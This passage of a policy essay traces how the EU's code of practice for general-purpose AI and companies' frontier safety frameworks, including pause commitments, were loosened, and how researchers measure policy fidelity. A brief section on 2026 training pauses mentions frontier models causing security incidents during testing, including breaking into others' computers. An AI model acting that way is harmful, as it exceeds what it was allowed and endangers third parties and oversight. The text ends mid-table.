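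The third draft removed discrimination from the required list of risks. Within a week, the digital rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the act's definition of systemic risk explicitly covers fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, part of the act's introductory text, names harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as examples. A joint letter from civil society groups, which CDT (2025) also published, complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis" and cited a news report that EU legislators had raised "great concern" about the Code.

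The letter also pointed out that the third draft required outside assessment only of risks the developer had identified. If a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, no outsider would have to test for it. The change to the list therefore also weakened the rule on outside evaluation, although the wording of that rule had just become stronger.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* shows how a company might read the list. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it as an example for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the third draft. Its summary of unacceptable risks has headings for cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not for discrimination. METR stated that the document was not its ideal framework, but a compliance team could easily start from a template like this one.

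One reason for the move is that the act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a cheap old model can sort job applications as unfairly as the newest one. Other parts of the act already deal with AI in hiring. But the recital that CDT cited shows that legislators also had discrimination in mind when they wrote about systemic risk. The definition is a good reason to treat discrimination differently from nerve agents, but a weaker reason to make assessing it optional.

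The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must list the risks their model could pose, working from broad types that include risks to fundamental rights. They then analyse the list and decide which risks are systemic. Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation count as systemic whatever the signatory decides. The process again covers discrimination, but a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

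### Outside evaluation and the fear of pre-approval

The first draft's rule on outside testing sounded strict but did not define "sufficient". Its drafters asked readers when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", so they already expected exceptions.

According to the box in the second draft, some respondents called for stricter requirements and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that outside assessment could be needlessly burdensome. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company could not release a model until an outsider approved it.

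The drafters answered each complaint. They limited outside assessment to models that might add new risk or that the company lacked the expertise to assess. If a company looked for an assessor in good faith and found none, it could assess the model itself and explain why. They clarified that a company could disagree with its assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement. They also defined who counted as a qualified assessor, which the first draft had not done.

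The third draft again required outside assessment unless a model qualified for an exemption. In the final text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless it is already proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to find an evaluator fail. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the comparison must be with a model already shown to comply with the Code and rests partly on similar benchmark results.

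Suppose one company trains a model clearly more capable than any on the market, and another releases a small update that performs like its predecessor. The first draft would have required outside testing for both. Under the final text, the more capable model still needs outside testing if an evaluator is available, while the update is probably exempt, provided its predecessor complied. Exempting the update adds little risk if benchmark results are a good guide to danger, but they are a poor guide if the update came with weaker safeguards.

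The exemption for companies that fail to find an evaluator is the more serious weakness, because it can apply to the most dangerous model. It also makes failed searches more likely, since evaluators will hire and train fewer staff if companies don't have to buy their services, and a company that may go without an evaluator has less reason to book early.

The final text is much stronger on access than the first draft, which promised evaluators only "enough time, model access, and compute budget". The Future of Life Institute's summary of the final appendices lists access to a model's activations and gradients (records of what happens inside it), its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Tlaie and Farrell (2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*) had argued for this kind of access in the same month as the third draft, because testers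 who see only a model's answers can miss risks hidden in its workings. Evaluators will also learn more from testing a model with its safeguards removed than from testing only the public version.

### What the public sees

Under the first draft, companies would have published their frameworks and model reports. They could have redacted anything that would increase systemic risk if published, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

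Developers replied that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the act. The second draft eased the rule by letting companies publish a model card or system card instead. Many companies already released these documents with new models and chose what went in them. The drafters wrote that they had eased the rule by "allowing the redaction of sensitive commercial information" where the benefit to society was small, but the first draft already allowed that in almost the same words.

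A reader who trusted the drafters' explanation would therefore misjudge the change. It is safer to compare the texts and use the explanations as evidence of who asked for which changes.

The third draft narrowed the commitment further, to information the public needs to understand systemic risks, and only where publication is necessary to assess and mitigate them. The final text names the documents again, but it requires only summaries and keeps the necessity condition. A company can argue that a detailed report to the AI Office is sufficient and that publishing more would add nothing. Of the four provisions, this one was weakened the most between the first draft and the final text.

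### Reports to the AI Office, and a safety case without the name

The first draft would have had companies send the AI Office their model reports before making the decisions the reports supported, especially before a release. Each report had to be the same document the company used internally. Officials could then have read the company's own reasoning while there was still time to object.

The drafters removed both requirements in the second draft. Developers worried that submitting a report early "might suggest requiring approval before deployment", so the drafters moved the deadline to the moment of release. They encouraged but did not require companies to send the report two weeks earlier.

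Respondents had a stronger objection to the requirement to submit the internal document. They warned that legal departments might insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin, because whatever staff wrote down would go to a regulator. The rule was meant to expose a company's reasoning, but it could have discouraged the company from writing that reasoning down. Without the rule, however, a company can keep one analysis for its managers and send a different one to the regulator, and no outsider could detect this decoupling.

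Other changes made the text stricter. The second draft specified that the AI Office's access to frameworks must be unredacted and set a deadline of five business days for providing it. Samwald and colleagues kept both requirements in the final text, which also requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If a company confirms its framework on the last permitted day and then takes all five business days to provide it, the AI Office sees it about a week before the release.

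The rules on serious incidents became stricter. The act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Under the second draft, companies were to concentrate on deaths and on damage to health, critical infrastructure, property and the environment. The draft left out breaches of fundamental rights, which are also serious incidents under the act. The final text includes them and sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for breaches of fundamental rights.

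The model report is a version of the safety case, although the drafters did not use that term. The second draft required the report to include "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the company's safety claims, and the conditions under which the conclusions would no longer hold. These requirements correspond to the argument, evidence, claims and scope that Buhl and colleagues ask for.

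The model report still lacks the authority's power to refuse, which the North Sea regime treated as fundamental. Developers objected to anything that looked like pre-approval, and the drafters removed it. The Commission can order a recall once a model is on the market, but a recall is a poor substitute if the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

### Three baselines and three verdicts

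Critics who call the final Code watered down are usually comparing it with an earlier draft. It is equally reasonable to compare it with the act or with the research literature, and the results differ. The table uses the 2023 white paper as the research baseline because the paper predates the drafting of the Code.

| Provision | Against the first draft | Against the AI Act | Against the 2023 white paper |
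|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Weaker: discrimination is no longer automatic | More detailed on four risks; leaves rights to each company's process | Close match |
| Outside evaluation | Weaker on exemptions, stronger on access | Stronger: the act does not require it | Partial: outside experts examine many models, but none can stop a release |
| Publication | Weaker | Stronger: Article 55 does not require it | Partial: the paper wanted disclosure, mainly so that regulators could see what developers do |
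| Reports to the AI Office | Weaker on timing, stronger on incidents | More detailed, with deadlines | Mostly kept |

The final Code's four required risks (first row) nearly match the white paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities, with harmful manipulation in place of tailored disinformation. When the drafters removed discrimination from the required risks, they moved closer to the white paper and further from both their own first draft and what CDT wanted. A researcher scoring the white paper's influence would therefore record the removal as higher fidelity, even though a civil rights lawyer would call it a dilution.

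The Code mostly adds to what the act requires. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted, when reporting on the first draft, that the act did not provide for outside audits and only touched on the subject in Recital 114. This strengthened the developers' position in the negotiation, because they were often right that a measure went beyond the act, and the drafters had no mandate to rewrite the law. It also means that the final rule on outside evaluation, even with its exemptions, goes further than the act.

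The first draft is the weakest of the three baselines for judging fidelity. It calls itself "light in detail" and says that measures "may be added, removed, or modified". Drafters who expect to be bargained down may also start high. If they had started with a modest text and kept all of it, the same final Code would look like a complete success. But the first draft is the right baseline for judging what lobbying achieved, because developers, civil society groups and governments were all responding to it.

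The white paper is the better test of whether a research idea survived, and it shows one serious gap in the Code. Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards to come from a process companies did not control. The Code's procedures largely meet that condition, since independent experts wrote them and any interested group could comment. But each company still writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it would under the Illinois bill. A signatory whose model fails those criteria must add safeguards and assess the model again, but a company with lenient criteria will seldom have to.

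### Signatures, powers and practice

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Anthropic, Cohere and IBM signed the Code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to keep their reading of the Code consistent.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it might influence norms elsewhere. OpenAI's governance framework covers both California's act and the Code, which is a sign of that influence, though the framework is the company's own account.

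The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission enforces the Code only indirectly, through the act. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed to assess its risks properly under Article 55. The company could reply that it had assessed them by other means, which the act allows. The provisions that go furthest beyond the act are therefore the hardest to enforce.

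Outsiders know little about practice under the Code, partly by design. Model reports go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential, and the public gets summaries at most. The Commission can also request information or test a model without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers in November 2025, nine months before enforcement began, so the comparison cannot show what the Commission's new powers changed. The two exemptions from outside evaluation would be the most useful thing to check, because a company must decide for each new model whether either applies. If the AI Office published how many models companies had released without outside evaluation, and under which exemption, readers could tell whether companies usually follow the rule or usually claim an exemption.

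## Commitments adopted and then loosened or not kept: frontier safety frameworks

AI companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, before the EU Code required its signatories to write down how they will manage systemic risk. These policies link the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models to the safeguards it will apply. The early frameworks included a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

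### A policy with a stopping rule

The idea for these frameworks comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was called ARC Evals. A developer that adopts such a policy states which capabilities its current protections can handle, and when it would pause deploying a model or making its models more capable until its protections are strong enough.

METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help and that nobody could steal the model's weights. If it couldn't prevent users from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would secure them as well as possible and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

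METR considered readiness to pause one of five key components of a responsible scaling policy. It hoped such policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Development would halt if tests found a dangerous capability and otherwise continue. Without the pause, the policies would offer supporters of a moratorium very little. Anthropic, which had published its own policy a week before METR's post, wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of that policy.

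As an exception, METR also allowed that a company might sometimes continue scaling if other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. One of its worries was "lack of fidelity in communication about what an RSP needs to do".

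### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to commitments modelled closely on this idea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep its risks below the company's thresholds.

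| Component | METR, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Specific observations that would make further scaling unsafe | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Four capability thresholds |
| Protections | The measures needed to contain catastrophic risk | An account of how the company will choose and apply mitigations | The company's own plans, and stronger recommendations for the whole industry |
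| Evaluation | Procedures that promptly catch warning signs | Assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training | Tests, with a published risk report every three to six months |
| Response | Readiness to pause until protections improve | No development or deployment if mitigations fail | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Accountability | Outsiders can verify and criticise; no rushed changes | Publication, and an explanation of what role outsiders have, "if at all" | Outside review in some cases, and a yearly check on procedure |

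The Seoul text kept all five components, and its stopping rule is at least as strict as METR's. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The opening paragraphs also let companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they publish their reasons. The promise not to develop is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading, a company that drops it and publishes its reasons has still complied.

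The UK government left out that qualification when it announced the agreement. Its press release said that leading companies had committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Readers would reasonably have thought the promise was harder to withdraw than it was.

Some signatories did not publish a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found frameworks from 12 companies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had signed in Seoul but published no framework. The paper does not list IBM or Samsung in either group. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a full framework.

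### What the graders measured

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks get between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

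These scores look poor partly because the benchmark is, in the paper's word, "aspirational". A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 51 per cent. A company could therefore score nearly three times the median by copying promises that its competitors have already published.

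The gaps they found are in the core components. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most kept discretion over significant actions such as pausing. Several measured risk relative to competitors. If every company allows itself whatever risk its rivals already pose, one careless developer can lower the standard for all.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than safety frameworks. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the five companies that appear in both assessments.

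| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The rankings nearly agree, but this is only limited confirmation, because the institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same headings as SaferAI's four dimensions. The two also graded different documents, since Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and the institute's panel had seen the 2026 version. The panel gave Anthropic the best grade for frameworks, even though the institute advised the company to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments".

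Averaged grades are a seriously flawed measure of fidelity, because a company can remove a core component and keep a high grade by doing well on everything else. The institute also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for frameworks, although neither had published one, and said their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They score whether a commitment is present, so a company gets credit even for a threshold that is far too high. They also can't see what happens inside a company. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

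xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version of August 2025 had no such thresholds. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed them because of the test results, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have expected some response to those results.

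METR lists what the policies share instead of scoring them. The shared elements in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include the timing of evaluations, accountability and procedures for updating the policy. The list describes accountability as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. It helps show how far the vocabulary has spread, but a company can have every element on paper and still have a weak policy.

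### Anthropic gives up the unconditional pause

Anthropic had already been revising its policy before it changed its pause commitment. The first version committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop training. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that the March 2025 version omitted this commitment and that no other company had made it.

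In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It reported at the same time that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The same policy revision also strengthened the commitments by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

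Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
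- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs.

If Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building such a model and one rival is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. METR worried about this kind of race in 2023.

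Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models are available. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

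Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for later models loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That alternative would have kept the pause commitment in the text while ensuring that a pause never happened, which is close to adoption in name only. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the text openly instead.

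Critics did not accept the argument from competition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was no longer promising to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". In a follow-up post he wrote that nothing in the new version is a commitment, and cited Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not meet its own industry recommendations at least while it is ahead. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast.

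Mowshowitz overstates his case, since Anthropic still promises to publish risk reports, get outside review in certain cases and delay in two situations. The LessWrong comment is harder to answer. People make binding commitments because they expect to want to back out later, and competition was always the most likely reason for a company to want to abandon a pause. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would have broken under pressure is worth little. If so, the mistake was to make the promise in 2023, when other people relied on it.

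Anthropic's best defence is that METR also made an exception allowing a company to carry on because of reckless rivals. Version 3.0 keeps much of the openness that METR asked for. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by comparing itself with competitors while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

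But METR made pausing the default, and a company had to exhaust its alternatives before it could continue, whereas version 3.0 makes continuing the default and has no such requirement. By the standard of 2023, this dilutes the response component, even though accountability has improved in places. Later updates have strengthened accountability further, for example by letting the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 (July 2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

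### What state law requires

A statute could stop companies from withdrawing their promises, but under the California, New York and Illinois laws each developer writes its own framework. California's act requires the framework to cover models the developer uses only internally and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

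The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The report treats the level of detail in a framework as a question California still has to settle. Annual independent audits in Illinois will start in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

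By making it riskier to break a promise, these laws also discourage companies from making one. Suppose one company promises to halt training whenever a model passes a biology threshold, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both carry on training, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to use the vaguer wording. The Illinois audits will not remove this incentive because they check only compliance.

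Companies can also put their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its scaling policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the scaling policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. If regulators treat only the compliance document as the legal framework, Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy without changing what the state can enforce. This weakens the hope that legislation will hold companies to their voluntary promises.

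The laws do require the developers they cover to have a framework, though they do not fix its content. Mistral could sign the Seoul commitments and publish nothing without any penalty, whereas a large developer covered by California's act must publish a framework.

### The White House Accord and the vocabulary of auditing

Tam writes that at the federal level the administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026. According to an Associated Press report from that month, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

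Researchers and legislators had proposed more detailed versions of all of these. Stelling and colleagues ask whether internal auditors check that a company's controls work, which is harder than checking that staff followed the policy. They also ask whether a board-level committee oversees risk and whether outside evaluators can publish their findings without interference.

In 2025, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic had the second-highest score on outside audit, 75 per cent, although its yearly review covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

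An external auditor is a weak safeguard unless somebody specifies what the auditor examines. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write. AI auditors have no equivalent standard for acceptable catastrophic risk, so a company could truthfully say it has an external auditor even if it hired a respected firm only to confirm that safety meetings happen on schedule.

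Under Anthropic's terms for outside review of its risk reports, the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. But Anthropic guarantees a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

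The accord's biggest weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Tam describes bipartisan bills in Congress that would require independent audits and create ways to suspend dangerous AI systems, but none has become law. Unlike those bills, the accord uses the vocabulary of auditing without making audits a legal requirement, and companies could meet its terms with an audit that never examines whether their models are safe.

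### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in summer and autumn 2026, after security incidents involving their own models during testing. The pauses are weaker evidence for safety frameworks than they first appear, because the companies' written policies explain little of them, even though METR had proposed stopping until protections improve.

Under Anthropic's policy, the duty to delay depends on how its most capable models compare with its competitors', and a security incident during a test does not trigger either promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even when the policy did not oblige it to. That clarification allowed the summer pause but did not require it.

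OpenAI's framework also gives its leadership wide discretion. According to Stelling and colleagues, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. The Future of Life Institute reports that both companies had already weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally when the incidents occurred. To show that a pause followed from its policy, a company would have to name the threshold its model had crossed and the clause that required it to stop.

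A defender of the frameworks could argue that they work indirectly. Anthropic says its policy led it to build stronger safeguards, such as filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Years of preparing evaluations may also have taught staff at both companies what to look for and made managers used to the idea of stopping. This is plausible, but confirming it would require internal records from both companies. A company without a framework might also have paused after its models broke into someone else's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits.

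The pauses count against one part of Anthropic's argument. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. A few months later, both paused some training without such an agreement. A company can evidently stop alone when the reason is urgent and the stop is limited. But METR's original idea could require much more, including an indefinite pause for the most dangerous capabilities, and these pauses are weak evidence that either company would accept that.

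The US government also intervened that summer, under a different kind of law. The Future of Life Institute reports that within days of Claude Fable 5's public release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under an export-control directive. The order did not depend on Anthropic's safety framework, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by rewriting the framework.

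METR wanted adopting a scaling policy to be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger. Someone who read both companies' policies in June 2026 could not have predicted the pauses from them, and could not use them to insist on another pause after the next incident.

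## How researchers have measured what survives when a policy spreads

Only about a dozen AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, the oldest in 2023, which is too little evidence to show how policies usually change as they spread. American state laws and public health programmes offer hundreds of cases over several decades, and researchers have measured what happened to them in five main ways. They have recorded whether a state adopted a policy, counted the provisions in its law, compared the wording, calculated how much the law demands, and checked what staff did in practice.

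Two hypothetical states will show how each method scores adoption in name only. Both start from a proposal that AI developers must send a regulator a safety case before releasing a model. One, the copying state, enacts the proposal almost word for word but changes "shall" to "may", so developers can ignore the requirement. The other, the rewording state, keeps the full duty but never uses the words "safety case".

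### Adopted or not

In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker ranked the American states by how quickly they took up new policies. Earlier work had followed yearly changes in spending or in the scope of particular programmes. Walker argued that the original decision to adopt was at least as critical, and he counted any programme that was new to a state, however many others already had it. He used 88 policies in fields from welfare to highways, according to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*. For each policy, a state's score is:

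(year of the last adoption − year this state adopted) ÷ (year of the last adoption − year of the first adoption)

The first state to adopt a policy scores 1 and the last scores 0, and a state's overall score is its average across all the policies. On the three state laws on frontier AI, California and New York, whose governors first signed in 2025, would score 1, and Illinois, which followed in 2026, would score 0. Walker also gave 0 to states that had not adopted at all, so Illinois would tie with states that have no such law, although it is the only one of the three that requires developers to hire an independent auditor.

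Boehmke and Skinner fixed part of this problem. Their score is a rate, calculated by dividing the number of policies a state adopted in a period by the number it could have adopted. If other states have 40 policies that a state lacks, and it adopts two of them that year, its rate for the year is 5 per cent. A late adopter now scores higher than a state that never adopts, and scores from different decades are easier to compare. They calculated the scores from more than 180 policies, including most of Walker's.

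Neither score depends on what a law contains. The copying state gets full credit under both, and a higher Walker score if it acts quickly. The rewording state gets credit only if whoever compiled the data recognised its law as the same policy. This matters more for finding out whether a particular idea survived than for Walker's original question, which was how willing states were to adopt new policies in general.

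### Counting provisions

To measure how much of a policy a state adopted, researchers list the provisions that kind of law can contain and count how many the state included. Political scientists call laws with more provisions more "comprehensive". Some found that later adopters learn from earlier ones and add provisions, but another argued that later adopters are more reluctant to depart from existing practice and so pass laws with fewer.

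Hays (1996), in *Influences on Reinvention during the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared how provisions evolved in three kinds of state law: child abuse reporting, compensation for crime victims, and public funding of election campaigns. Hays found that how states changed the laws depended on the level of controversy, learning from other states, political characteristics and local context. A researcher who studied only one of these policies could have mistaken its pattern for a general rule.

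In *Lobbying, learning and policy reinvention*, Yu, Jennings and Butler (2020) studied state laws against drunk driving, where Mothers Against Drunk Driving is the best-known lobby. Each observation pairs two states in a given year to detect whether the first followed the second. Earlier research had shown that states are more likely to adopt policies that succeeded elsewhere. Yu and colleagues argue that learning from other states can also make the adopted law more comprehensive, and that this effect depends on lobbying because interest groups also provide information about what works.

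The copying state's score in a provision count depends on whether the coder asks what the law mentions or what it requires. Its law mentions sending a safety case to a regulator but does not require it. The graders of AI companies' safety frameworks asked what was required when they gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". The rewording state does well under either question, provided the coder looks for the duty instead of the exact phrase.

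An unweighted count also treats every provision as equally important. A coder might list five provisions for a child abuse reporting law: who must report, which harms they must report, a deadline, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a penalty for not reporting. A law without the penalty and a law without the deadline would both score four out of five, but losing the penalty matters more, because reporting then depends on a doctor's conscience. To distinguish the two laws, someone has to decide beforehand which provisions are core, as with any other judgement of fidelity.

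### Comparing the words

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, worried that coding schemes draw attention to a law's most prominent sections and miss details of its language. To remove the coder's judgement, they had a computer compare whole texts. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies, half economic and half social, that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. An interest group had circulated a model bill for six of the 12 policies.

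Their measure, cosine similarity, comes from software that detects plagiarism. The computer counts how often each word appears in two texts, A and B, and calculates:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Aᵢ is the number of times word *i* appears in A, and Bᵢ the number of times it appears in B. The result is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Before calculating it, Hansen and colleagues removed very common words such as "the" and "of", because these appear in every bill. They multiplied the result by 100 and, for each new law, kept only its highest score against any earlier state's law.

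Suppose a state copies the safety case proposal but changes one word. The original reads, "Before releasing a model, the developer shall send the regulator a safety case for the model. The regulator publishes a summary of the safety case and keeps the safety case on file."

| Words | Count in the proposal | Count in the copying state's law |
|---|---|---|
| safety, case | 3 each | 3 each |
| model, regulator | 2 each | 2 each |
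| releasing, developer, send, publishes, summary, keeps, file | 1 each | 1 each |
| shall | 1 | 0 |
| may | 0 | 1 |

The top of the formula is 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 7 = 33. Each text's squared counts add up to 34, so the bottom is √34 × √34 = 34. The score is 33/34, or about 97 out of 100, even though the changed law no longer obliges anyone to do anything. In a bill of several thousand words, the same change would lower the score even less.

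The rewording state writes, "No company may deploy an AI system until it has given the authority a written argument that the system is safe. The authority posts an abstract online and retains the original." After common words are removed, the two texts share no words, so the score is 0. Two real bills on the same subject would share some vocabulary, so the gap would be smaller, but the method would still rank the two states in the wrong order on fidelity.

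Real laws show the same problem. Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law protects people who use deadly force to defend themselves. Oklahoma's 2011 version scores 88.0 against it, far above the average of 63 for all 12 policies. But Oklahoma extended the protection to people at work, which Hansen and colleagues call an extremely important expansion. Legislators can also copy mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council.

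Hansen and colleagues also removed all numbers from the bills before comparing them. This matters especially for AI because frontier AI laws depend on numbers, such as 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue, and 72 hours to report an incident. If a state copied California's act but raised the computing threshold a hundredfold, so that it covered hardly any models, the score would not change as long as the threshold was written in figures.

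Hansen and colleagues wanted to know which legislatures copy, and cosine similarity shows that for hundreds of bills with little effort. It can also help an evaluator find where a text came from. But a person still has to read the differences between texts, and the shortest differences may matter most.

### How much the law demands

A renewable portfolio standard is a law that requires a minimum share of a state's electricity to come from sources such as wind and solar power. By April 2009, 30 American states and the District of Columbia had one, according to the working paper *Renewable Portfolio Standards* (Yin and Powers, 2009). Prominent critics had called these laws ineffective or largely symbolic. Two statistical studies had treated the laws as identical, recording only whether a state had one. A third had used the percentage written in the law.

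Yin and Powers thought that percentage could mislead for two reasons. Some states exempt many electricity companies: Montana's standard covered only investor-owned utilities, with 45 per cent of the state's electricity sales. Many states also let companies count wind farms and other plants that existed before the law passed. Yin and Powers therefore calculated an "incremental requirement", the new renewable electricity a law calls for as a share of all sales:

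(required share × share of sales covered × total sales − existing renewable generation that counts) ÷ total sales

Two invented laws show how much difference this makes.

| | Ambitious-looking law | Modest-looking law |
|---|---|---|
| Required share | 20% | 8% |
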